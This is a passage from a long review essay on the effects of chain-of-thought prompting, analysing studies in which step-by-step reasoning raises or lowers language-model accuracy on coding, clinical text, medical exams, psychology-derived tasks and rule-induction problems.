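Other evidence on tuning is mixed. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, the step-by-step prompt raised the score of davinci's instruction-tuned successor by about 40 points and that of davinci itself by about 16. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K when both got a zero-shot CoT prompt. For Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters, the drop was 32.67%. But this compares two models under one prompt, and a tuned model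 can score lower than its base version and still gain from the prompt. The tuned models also matched or beat the base models when the prompt included worked examples, which could mean that they had more trouble with the answer format than with the mathematics.

### How much truncation explains

The comment increased the smallest tuned Qwen model's average reply length from 227 tokens to 339. The number of replies that hit the length limit without a complete block of code rose from 2 (1.2%) to 15 (9.1%). All of these failed because their code was incomplete.

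Under a length limit, every score is a mixture:

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

For this model the second part is zero. Without the comment it finished 98.8% of its replies and 66.7% of those passed, which makes 65.9% overall. With the comment it finished 90.9%, and 52.3% of those passed, which makes 47.6%. (These totals differ slightly from the main results, 64.6% and 49.4%, so they too may come from a separate run.)

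Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation accounts for about 5 points, roughly a third of the loss. It can't account for all of it, because even if all 15 unfinished replies had been correct, the model would have solved 93 problems with the comment, compared with 108 without it.

The rest of the loss is among the replies that fit within the length limit, whose accuracy fell by 14.4 points. That figure probably understates the drop, because replies likely exceed the limit more often on hard problems, which would leave easier problems among those that fit.

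On other tasks, truncation can lower accuracy much more. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with reasoning and a 512-token limit, accuracy on GSM8K was 99.0% when the reply ended by itself and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. Easy problems need shorter solutions, so some of that gap would exist without any limit. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Google's Gemini solved 67% of a set of competition mathematics problems with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. Gemini is one of the strongest models available, so a loss of this kind does not show that a model cannot reason. The evaluator may have allowed too few tokens.

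### What is left unexplained

Nobody has shown why the tuned model's finished programs got worse. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the model treats the comment as an instruction to give an explanation, which then competes with the code. They did not sort the failures by type, so their results don't distinguish between a bad plan, a function with the wrong name and a reply containing two conflicting programs.

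They also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the prompt contained the comment. In all four small models, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time within the first four layers. So the comment affects internal activity even in models whose scores it doesn't change. This is expected, because the two prompts contain different words, and it doesn't explain why one model gets worse.

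The tuned model solved 39 of the 82 problems with no comment, 28 with "Think step by step before implementing", and 40 with "Plan your solution before coding", which also asks for thought first. So the harm came from one particular instruction, and a different request to think might have done none. Kojima and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in text-davinci-002.

For DeepSeek, Ghoshal and colleagues favor the explanation that its tuning data contained mostly bare code, while Qwen's contained code with explanations around it. The reply lengths fit this, since the comment added 112 tokens to the tuned Qwen model's replies and 2 to DeepSeek's. They could not check the explanation because they had no access to the companies' training data.

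### Three general-purpose models

Kurtulush also used HumanEval to test the same three tuned models that gained so much on mathematics. The last column gives the scores Alibaba reported for all three in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct | CoT | CoT gain | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 74.4 | 45.7 | −28.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 51.8 | 61.0 | +9.1 | 72.6 |
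| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 62.2 | 85.4 | +23.2 | 88.4 |

Read from top to bottom, these results look like a capability threshold that depends on size, and Kurtulush describes the pattern as a "model-size-dependent transition". The loss at 7 billion parameters and the gain at 32 billion are statistically significant, but Llama's gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The first two rows are evidence against a size threshold. Their gains differ by 38 points, which the difference between 7 and 8 billion parameters can't explain. The models come from different companies, with different training data and tuning.

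Of the two remaining models, both Qwen, the larger solved 102 problems directly and the smaller solved 122. The larger model has more than four times the parameters and a higher published score, so it should not have done worse, and its direct score looks too low. The most likely cause is the length limit, which was 256 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for replies with reasoning. The small tuned model in Ghoshal and colleagues' study averaged 227 tokens without being told to think, so a model that adds even a short explanation to its code could easily exceed the 256-token limit.

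The other possible explanation is a scoring error, since one has already occurred. An earlier draft gave the 32-billion-parameter model a direct score of 15.9%. Kurtulush then found that leftover formatting markers in the replies had made correct programs crash, and removing them raised the score to 62.2%. The breakdown of HumanEval by serial depth was apparently never updated, as its direct scores still average 15.9%. Those scores fall from 28.6% on the shallowest problems to zero on deeper ones, but they are not evidence that depth makes programming harder, because they appear to include the formatting error.

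The 28.7-point loss is harder to dismiss. Truncation is an unlikely cause, because a limit of 2,048 tokens leaves plenty of room for a short function. The scoring program might be responsible. It runs the longest marked block of Python in the reply, but if there is no marked block it tries to run the whole reply, so an explanation containing unmarked code would crash. Kurtulush calls the loss genuine but unexplained. It isn't typical of tuned models with 7 billion parameters, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba built by training Qwen2.5 on much more code, lost only 0.6 points at that size.

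### Bigger models that lose

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, extended the range upward. They gave "Let's think step by step" to six models, the largest of known size having 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Here are the tuned models of known size from all three studies, in order of size, with their HumanEval scores in percent:

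| Model | Parameters (billions) | Study | Direct | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 | Ghoshal and colleagues | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 | Ghoshal and colleagues | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | Kurtulush | 74.4 | 45.7 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | Ghoshal and colleagues | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | Jin and colleagues | 78.0 | 78.7 | +0.6 |
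| Llama 3.1 | 8 | Kurtulush | 51.8 | 61.0 | +9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 | Ghoshal and colleagues | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | Jin and colleagues | 92.1 | 86.0 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | Kurtulush | 62.2 | 85.4 | +23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 | Jin and colleagues | 89.6 | 88.4 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 | Jin and colleagues | 93.9 | 86.0 | −7.9 |

The gains don't follow model size. The prompt clearly makes the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, but it doesn't affect a model of nearly the same size, and the largest model in the table, with 480 billion parameters, loses 8 points. That last loss is probably real. The model failed 10 problems without the prompt and 23 with it, and even if no problem was failed both times, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time.

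All six models that Jin and colleagues tested had lower average scores across six Python benchmarks with the step-by-step prompt, some only slightly. The two Qwen3 models lost the most, 4.6 and 5.8 points. Jin and colleagues suspect that this is because these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but that is a guess based on two such models from one family. Both models had the same scores on BigCodeBench, 31.8% without the prompt and 14.2% with it, which might point to a shared formatting problem.

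Results for a single model can also change sign from one set of problems to the next. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder lost 6.6 points on MBPP, where the problems are simple, and gained 13.3 on MHPP, a harder set. (Its direct score on MHPP was only 8.6%, so the gain may be partly another case of a baseline that started too low.)

Jin and colleagues also gave the models plans written by GPT-5-Mini. With these plans, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 82.3% on HumanEval, compared with 78.7% with its own thinking, and the 480-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% instead of 86.0%. A stronger model's plan may give away much of the solution to the small model, but that explanation is less convincing for the large one, which already solved 94% of the problems directly. Both models could make good use of a plan, but "Let's think step by step" did not get them to write one as good.

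## Clinical text: ninety-five models, most of them made worse

Most models can do something useful with hospital notes, but none does very well, so a prompt can either help or hurt. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks, with and without a request to reason step by step. (A different group wrote *When More is Less*.) Most models did worse with reasoning, including all of the strongest.

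### The tasks and the two prompts

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 59 sets of real medical text, including hospital records, case reports and online consultations, in nine languages. The tasks have about 138,000 test items in total and include predicting whether a patient will die, picking out drugs and doses, assigning billing codes and summarizing notes. The models range from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters and include medical models and reasoning models.

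The baseline prompt explicitly requested a direct answer, specifying a format and adding "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The other prompt specified the same format but told the model to work "in a step-by-step fashion" and put a detailed analysis before the result. Neither prompt contained worked examples.

A separate program for each task extracted the answer. Classification tasks are scored by accuracy, extraction tasks by a measure that penalizes both missed and false items, and summaries and free-text answers by how many words they share with a reference text. A model's overall score is its average across the 87 tasks, from 0 to 100, so the gains and losses here are in points of a score that mixes accuracy with other measures.

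### Losses at every level of ability

Wu and colleagues report that 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower with reasoning. The average score fell by 2.3 points, from about 32 to about 30. GPT-4o dropped from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, from 44.8 to 43.3. BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, lost the most, falling from 20.4 to 10.8.

To see whether ability mattered, Wu and colleagues sorted the models by their direct scores into five tiers of 19. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the other columns are averages or counts of their results for individual models.

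| Tier | Average direct score | Average change (% of direct score) | Average change (points) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 41.9 | −5.82 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 20–40% | 38.7 | −6.67 | −2.6 | 2 |
| 40–60% | 34.5 | −7.19 | −2.4 | 4 |
| 60–80% | 27.8 | −8.63 | −2.4 | 2 |
| Bottom 20% | 17.9 | −9.86 | −1.9 | 3 |

The loss in points is nearly the same in every tier, and the weakest models lose the least. Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompt hurts stronger models less, but this is true only when the loss is measured as a percentage of a model's score. A model that scores 18 and loses 1.9 points has lost about a tenth of its score, while one that scores 42 and loses 2.4 has lost about a seventeenth.

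Even the trend in percentages is less certain than it looks. The paper reports an almost perfect linear fit (R² = 0.973), but the line is fitted to five tier averages, which hide large differences between models in the same tier. Without BioMistral, the bottom tier would have lost 7.8%, less than the tier above it. If the 95 models count as independent, chance would produce a trend this strong about 8% of the time.

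Measuring the harm in points may also understate it in the bottom tier, because of a floor effect. Sorting models by the direct score that is also the baseline introduces another bias, though this one should make the top tier look worse. We therefore can't tell from these results whether more capable models are harmed less.

The results are clearer about a capability threshold. All 19 models in the top tier scored lower with reasoning, and the 11 that improved were all in the lower four tiers. (The paper reports 13 that improved, apparently because its list includes two extra models.) If reasoning started to help above some level of ability, the strongest models should have gained. Only three of the 11 gains are larger than the margin of error, all from Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. If a threshold exists for these tasks, it lies above the best 2025 models in the study, which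 newer models have since overtaken.

### Built-in reasoning helped on the same tasks

Eleven of the 19 models in the top tier are reasoning models, so many of the best direct scores already include reasoning. Users can turn the built-in reasoning on or off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of the step-by-step prompt. The table gives each model's score with the direct prompt, then with the step-by-step prompt.

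| Qwen3, parameters (billions) | Built-in reasoning off | Change | Built-in reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.2 → 16.6 | +1.4 | 20.4 → 18.9 | −1.5 |
| 1.7 | 22.0 → 22.8 | +0.8 | 26.3 → 27.7 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 33.3 → 33.2 | −0.1 | 38.5 → 37.0 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 33.9 → 33.3 | −0.6 | 40.0 → 37.1 | −2.9 |
| 14 | 36.8 → 34.6 | −2.2 | 40.2 → 37.1 | −3.1 |
| 30 (3 active) | 36.2 → 36.9 | +0.7 | 40.9 → 39.4 | −1.5 |
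| 32 | 39.3 → 32.8 | −6.5 | 41.0 → 34.5 | −6.5 |
| 235 (22 active) | 39.2 → 38.0 | −1.2 | 41.6 → 40.1 | −1.5 |

Turning on built-in reasoning raised the direct score at all eight sizes, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. So reasoning can help on clinical text, and the loss comes from something specific to the prompt. The reasoning that models learn in training may be better than the reasoning the prompt produces. It also stays separate from the answer, whereas with the prompt the analysis and the strictly formatted answer go in the same reply.

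With built-in reasoning off, the two smallest models did better with the prompt and most of the larger ones did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if a model had to be a minimum size to benefit.

### Whether formatting explains the loss

A model lost points for a badly formatted reply even if its reasoning was sound. On classification tasks, the scoring program replaced an unreadable answer with a random label, and on other tasks it treated the answer as blank. If the step-by-step prompt made more replies unreadable, scores would fall for that reason alone. A model that averages 40 would lose 2.4 points if another 6% of its replies counted as blank.

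Formatting was a problem for some models. The BRIDGE paper reports that several small and medical models had low rates of valid replies, and for one analysis Wu and colleagues used only models whose replies to the step-by-step prompt were valid more than 90% of the time. But the main averages include all models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 6.5 points whether its built-in reasoning was on or off, which also looks more like a formatting problem than bad reasoning. Rescoring only the items where the replies with and without the step-by-step prompt were both readable would show how much of the loss remains.

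Truncation is a less likely cause. The study doesn't report a length limit, but in a check of replies from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 on three tasks, at most 0.5% were incomplete, including any that were cut off.

Another possibility is that the models lack information they can't get by reasoning, such as what counts as a symptom in a particular set of notes, or how much of a phrase to copy. Examples show these conventions. When the prompt included five solved examples instead of a request to reason, 91 of the 95 models improved. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 29.0 to 43.5 with examples, but only to 29.4 with step-by-step reasoning.

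### Other wordings

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four more pairs of prompts on four models. One new prompt asked the model to reason "like a clinical expert", and another asked it to break the task into steps as a clinician would. The table gives the change in points.

| Model | Original | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −3.10 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.89 | −2.24 |
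| Mistral Large, 123 billion | −3.40 | −3.03 | −3.35 | −2.76 | −2.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | −2.70 | −2.24 | −1.47 | −3.27 | −1.94 |
| Athene-V2, 72 billion | −2.40 | −1.72 | −1.19 | −3.11 | −1.70 |

All 20 changes are negative, so the loss does not depend on one unlucky choice of wording. But wording does affect its size, since the loss for Qwen2.5 more than doubles from the best pair to the worst. The four models are not fully independent, because Athene-V2 is a variant of Qwen2.5. All four are large, so the check offers no evidence about small models. Every pair also combines reasoning with a strict format, so the check can't rule out a formatting problem.

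### What Wu and colleagues measured about the causes

Wu and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to errors that build up over long reasoning and to reasoning that strays from the patient's record. The patterns they measured fit this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the reasoning.

To examine length, Wu and colleagues sorted each model's replies on each task into ten groups by the number of words of reasoning. GPT-4o lost about 5% of its direct score on the items with the shortest reasoning and about 15% on those with the longest. They say that comparing the two prompts on the same items within each group controls for difficulty, but it does so only in part, because a model may write more on hard items and the prompt may also lower scores more on those items. In the BRIDGE paper's comparison of 21 recent large models, by contrast, the models that wrote more tended to score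 higher, largely because reasoning models write a lot.

They also used software to find the medical terms in each record and in the model's reasoning. The prompt did less harm where the two sets of terms matched better. But direct answers, which include no written reasoning, were also more accurate on those items, so some of the pattern must be due to the items being easier.

Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. This may mean that models misread them, or only that tasks full of measurements are harder.

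OpenAI's o3 model reviewed the reasoning of four models on one task about predicting death and two about diagnosis. It looked for three types of error: hallucinations (claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports), omissions of facts the task required, and incomplete reasoning. The last column gives each model's change in points across all 87 tasks.

| Model | Hallucination (%) | Omission (%) | Incomplete (%) | Change in score |
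|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 23.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 25.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −3.1 |
| Me-LLaMA, 70 billion | 27.5 | 87.8 | 96.8 | −3.1 |

A clinician checked a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. This shows that o3 raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed. The clinician also noticed that models sometimes treated a condition from a patient's past as current.

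These errors don't explain the size of the losses. GPT-4o hallucinated least but had the largest loss. Me-LLaMA, a medical model, gave incomplete reasoning almost every time but lost no more than Llama 3.3. The comparison is rough because the error rates come from only three of the 87 tasks. Wu and colleagues also did not review direct answers, which may contain similar hidden mistakes.

### Medical results from 2026

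Several later studies found the same kind of harm on other medical tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested Google's medical model MedGemma on 4,183 questions. Step-by-step reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points in accuracy that is not plausibly due to chance. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, but continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

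That example fits the idea that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong. But *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) suggests that answers often don't depend on the written reasoning, and in those cases mistakes in the reasoning can't be what lowers the score. Models were no more accurate with reasoning than when they answered directly, and for most models, corrupting the reasoning left accuracy unchanged. When the researchers edited a key detail in the question, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", the new detail appeared in the models' reasoning only 10.5% of the time.

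The best evidence that reasoning depends on understanding the patient's data correctly comes from medical images. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.9% to 66.2% on questions about scans, although the same model gained from reasoning on non-medical images. When the researchers marked the relevant region and added an expert's description, the model scored 84.4% directly and 84.5% with reasoning. The loss from reasoning also disappeared in two of the three other models. Unlike Wu and colleagues' comparison of medical terms, this experiment changed the information the model received.

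Two studies report benefits, but neither is strong evidence against the clinical results. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) found that built-in reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on questions about health records by 9.1 points, but this was only two more correct answers. In *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 made fewer errors with reasoning when grading 79 records written by medical students. However, the baseline was a one-example prompt rather than a plain direct answer, and checking a record against a list of requirements is a different task from extracting data in a fixed format.

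### A crossing point on exam questions

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, did find a point at which reasoning starts to help. They tested five Google models on MIRAGE (7,663 medical questions), 655 questions from Israeli medical board exams, and PubMedQA (1,000 questions about research papers). Wu and colleagues also tested all five models, so the table compares the two studies' results, given as the change from reasoning in points.

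| Model | MIRAGE | Board exams | PubMedQA, no abstract | PubMedQA, with abstract | Clinical text (BRIDGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | −6.9 | −6.9 | −22.2 | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −3.9 | −1.7 | −4.1 | +4.4 | −0.4 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | −0.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 | −16.9 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | +3.1 | +5.5 | −3.1 | +8.4 | −2.4 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | +1.8 | +6.4 | −8.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |

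On MIRAGE and the board exams, chain-of-thought prompting lowers the small models' scores and raises the large models' scores, as the threshold idea predicts. Formatting explains little of this, because the evaluators could extract an answer from all but 0.5% to 2% of replies. But on clinical text, chain-of-thought prompting lowers the scores of the same large models. Any threshold for these models therefore depends on the task, even within medicine.

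Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula put the threshold at about 8 billion parameters, but they tested no model between 4 and 27 billion, so it could be anywhere in that range. The PubMedQA losses without the abstract are also hard to interpret, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 21.2% there with direct answers, which is worse than guessing even among four options.

The smallest model may still benefit from reasoning, despite its loss on MIRAGE. It scored 34.6% directly and 27.7% with a step-by-step prompt, but 46.2% when the researchers kept asking it to continue until it had written at least 1,024 tokens. Some other difference between the two procedures, perhaps in how the model gave its final answer, probably contributed to that improvement. A minimum of only 128 tokens raised the score to 37.1%, even though replies to the ordinary step-by-step prompt were typically 100 to 200 tokens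 long.

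## Tasks on which reasoning makes capable models worse

Strong models did worse on clinical text when they reasoned step by step, but strict answer formats may have caused some of that loss. Tasks from psychology are a cleaner test. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Step-by-step reasoning made capable models much worse on three of them.

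Liu and colleagues mostly changed only the prompt. Some later studies instead switched a model's built-in reasoning on and off, which can have a different effect from changing the prompt.

### Strings from a hidden grammar

In the first task, the prompt contains 15 letter strings that follow hidden rules, and the model must classify a new string as valid or invalid under the same rules. The rules form a small network with a letter on each link, and a string is valid if a path from start to finish spells it out.

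The classic human studies used a single network, but Liu and colleagues generated 100, with 44 test strings each, for 4,400 questions in total. Half of the strings were valid, and the rest each had one wrong letter. One prompt told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the other asked it to reason first.

On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered directly and 62.5% when it reasoned first, a drop of 31.5 points. Guessing would give 50%. Having GPT-4o write five lines of thought and then vote for the best one raised the score only to 64.6%.

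The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two models rather than two prompts. It is the gap between GPT-4o's direct answers and those of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that scored 57.7% on the same subset. Since o1-preview always reasoned, it couldn't be tested without reasoning, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of built-in reasoning. It does suggest that training a model to reason had not solved the problem. The o1-preview score was 4.8 points from GPT-4o's score with the reasoning prompt, a difference that chance could explain.

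According to Liu and colleagues, people generalize better from statistical patterns when they don't try to describe them, because describing a pattern leads them to look for a definite rule. The same may be true of models, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### Faces and vehicles

The second task comes from a study in which people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from eight similar faces. Those who had first written a description of the face got it right 38% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. The models saw one computer-generated face and chose which of five other images showed the same person. The reasoning prompt added "Let's think step by step". These are the results on 500 problems, in percent:

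| Model | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
| InternVL2, 76 billion | 15.8 | 13.8 | −2.0 |
| InternVL2, 26 billion | 9.2 | 6.0 | −3.2 |

All six models did worse with the chain-of-thought prompt, although chance could explain the larger InternVL2's loss. The weakest models often replied that all the images showed the same person, which put them below the 20% expected from guessing and left little room for a further drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors more than doubled, from 11 to 26, although its loss looks small because it made so few mistakes with the direct prompt. The direct prompt did not ask for the answer alone, so some models may have described the faces anyway. If they did, the true losses from reasoning are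 larger.

In the third task, the model learns categories that have exceptions. It labels ten vehicles, one at a time, as suited to a cold or a warm climate, and is told after each guess whether it was right. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right in a single round or has completed 15 rounds. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers", points to the correct label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has its own license plate, and the earlier guesses and corrections stay in the model's input, so after the first round the model could look up each answer.

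GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 rounds to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o reached about eight correct labels out of ten after four or five rounds and then stopped improving. A model that followed the general rule and ignored the exceptions would also get eight out of ten, which fits well with Liu and colleagues' explanation that reasoning made the model rely on the rule. The average of 12.5 rounds probably understates the harm, because the test ended after 15 rounds even if the model had not learned the list.

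### Where models did not follow the human pattern

On the other three tasks, thinking in words hurts people but did not consistently hurt models. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons people do worse on these tasks don't apply to models.

One task asks whether two statements contradict each other, for example "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at this if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o got much better. On one set of statements it scored 53.2% directly, barely above chance, and 93.9% with reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best direct score on that set, 73.2%, and it fell to 68.2% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model has to do reasonably well without reasoning before reasoning can hurt it. (This is the floor effect again.)

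In another task, the model receives a picture of two cups, one partly filled, and estimates how much water the empty one needs so that water reaches both rims at the same tilt. People do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience of tilting cups. When answering directly, they chose the correct water level from four options 35% to 42% of the time, and reasoning made no significant difference.

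The last task is choosing the best of four apartments. In the human study, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each and chose better if something distracted them before they decided. Models got 320 statements but could refer back to all of them, so the task became adding up advantages and disadvantages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points with reasoning. GPT-4o changed little when the best apartment was only slightly better than the rest and gained 7 points when the difference was large. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest choices, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

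The explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another version of these three tasks might have reproduced the human result, though they tried many. Even with the three exceptions included, choosing tasks from psychology was a good way to find cases where reasoning hurts performance. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' tests, where average gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks were small, and found that losses were significantly more common and larger on the psychology tasks.

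### Addition and guitar chords

Evidence that the prompt "Let's think step by step" could hurt strong models on easy tasks goes back to at least 2023. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with and without the prompt on familiar tasks and altered versions of them, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The prompt helped in most cases, but it substantially lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary two-digit addition and on addition in base 16. It also made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consistently worse at giving the finger positions for chords on instruments in standard tuning.

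The researchers suggest two explanations but did not test either. A request to think step by step may imply that a task is harder than it is, so the model overcomplicates it. Or the model may have memorized the answers without learning how to work them out, so it makes mistakes when it has to spell out the process. The second explanation fits chord charts and simple sums in base 10, but is less convincing for base 16, which models have presumably seen far less often.

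### Rules that a model infers from examples

Reasoning also hurts on many other tasks that, like the grammar task, require a model to work out a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets, including grid puzzles, lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Each prompt contained solved examples without reasoning, so the two conditions differed only in whether the instruction told the model to reason or to answer directly. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average, or about a fifth more correct answers. The gap widened with more examples on two datasets where the researchers varied the number.

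Reasoning lowers accuracy partly because it puts more text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they moved a model's reasoning before the examples, so that the answer came right after the examples, accuracy rose substantially. But the content of the reasoning also did harm, since accuracy was still lower than with direct answers, and on two datasets models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem.

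The models' written reasoning was often wrong. When they reasoned about one invented language, models stated the correct rule and applied it properly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers were right. Models can apparently use some patterns that they can't state, and a wrong explanation seems to interfere with this.

Zheng and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on three of the datasets. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 averaged 26.8% with its built-in reasoning, and V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answers. R1 was 6.8 points worse at translating sentences into a formal language and 6.5 points better at completing visual patterns written out as symbols. Trained reasoning therefore seems to avoid the average loss that the prompt causes, but on these tasks it brought no overall benefit and used roughly 13 times as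 many tokens. The two models also differ in training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the differences in their scores.

### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Some 2026 models allow that cleaner comparison. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks about individual characters, such as counting letters. These tasks are awkward for language models because a token often contains several letters. Reasoning might help, since it lets a model spell out a word before answering.

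With Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered the score on one task, recognizing palindromes (strings that read the same backward). The effect depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The table gives accuracy in percent on 800 strings:

| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
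| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

The loss with four examples came mostly from the model failing to recognize palindromes, on which its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 77.3%. The loss is not due to chance, since the reported statistics imply that 55 answers went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right. Formatting did not cause it either, because the scoring program could read every reply.

Built-in reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples, which is the condition closest to zero-shot CoT. The examples showed only answers, without reasoning, which may have interfered with the model's reasoning, but Larni and colleagues did not test this. They point out that switching modes changes the input format and reply length, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

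Reasoning made almost no difference for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on four of the tasks, because the model already got nearly everything right without it.

We can't infer from these results how "Let's think step by step" would affect the same models. On clinical text, the prompt lowered the scores of most Qwen3 models while their built-in reasoning raised them, so one kind of reasoning can help on a task where the other hurts.

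Other recent studies find mixed effects from built-in reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), it helped with commonsense questions that depend on social context, but hurt on some trick questions about wording or physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models failed more often on questions about what other people believe or intend when they reasoned longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning helped.

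Long reasoning alone is weak evidence of harm, because a model may write more when it is already struggling. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones, which the study attributed to models giving up on promising ideas too early. To see whether reasoning makes an answer worse, researchers have to check what the model would have answered at earlier points in its reasoning.

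### How a model abandons a right answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, five of which work with images. They cut off the reasoning after every line, added a sentence that made the model answer at once, and checked the answer. They counted a case as "harmful overthinking" if the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

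In one example, the model had to say what would happen in a food web if the gulls disappeared. At first it correctly answered that krill would decrease, but it kept going and changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation. In another, it correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then wrote that only two were missing on the right side and changed the total to five. In a third, it found the correct angle of 65 degrees, but then wrote that if 2x is 23 degrees, x is 61.

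The table gives accuracy in percent for the two language-only models. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. The first column of scores is a forced baseline, and the last is what a model would score if it always stopped at its first right answer.

| Model | Benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
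|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

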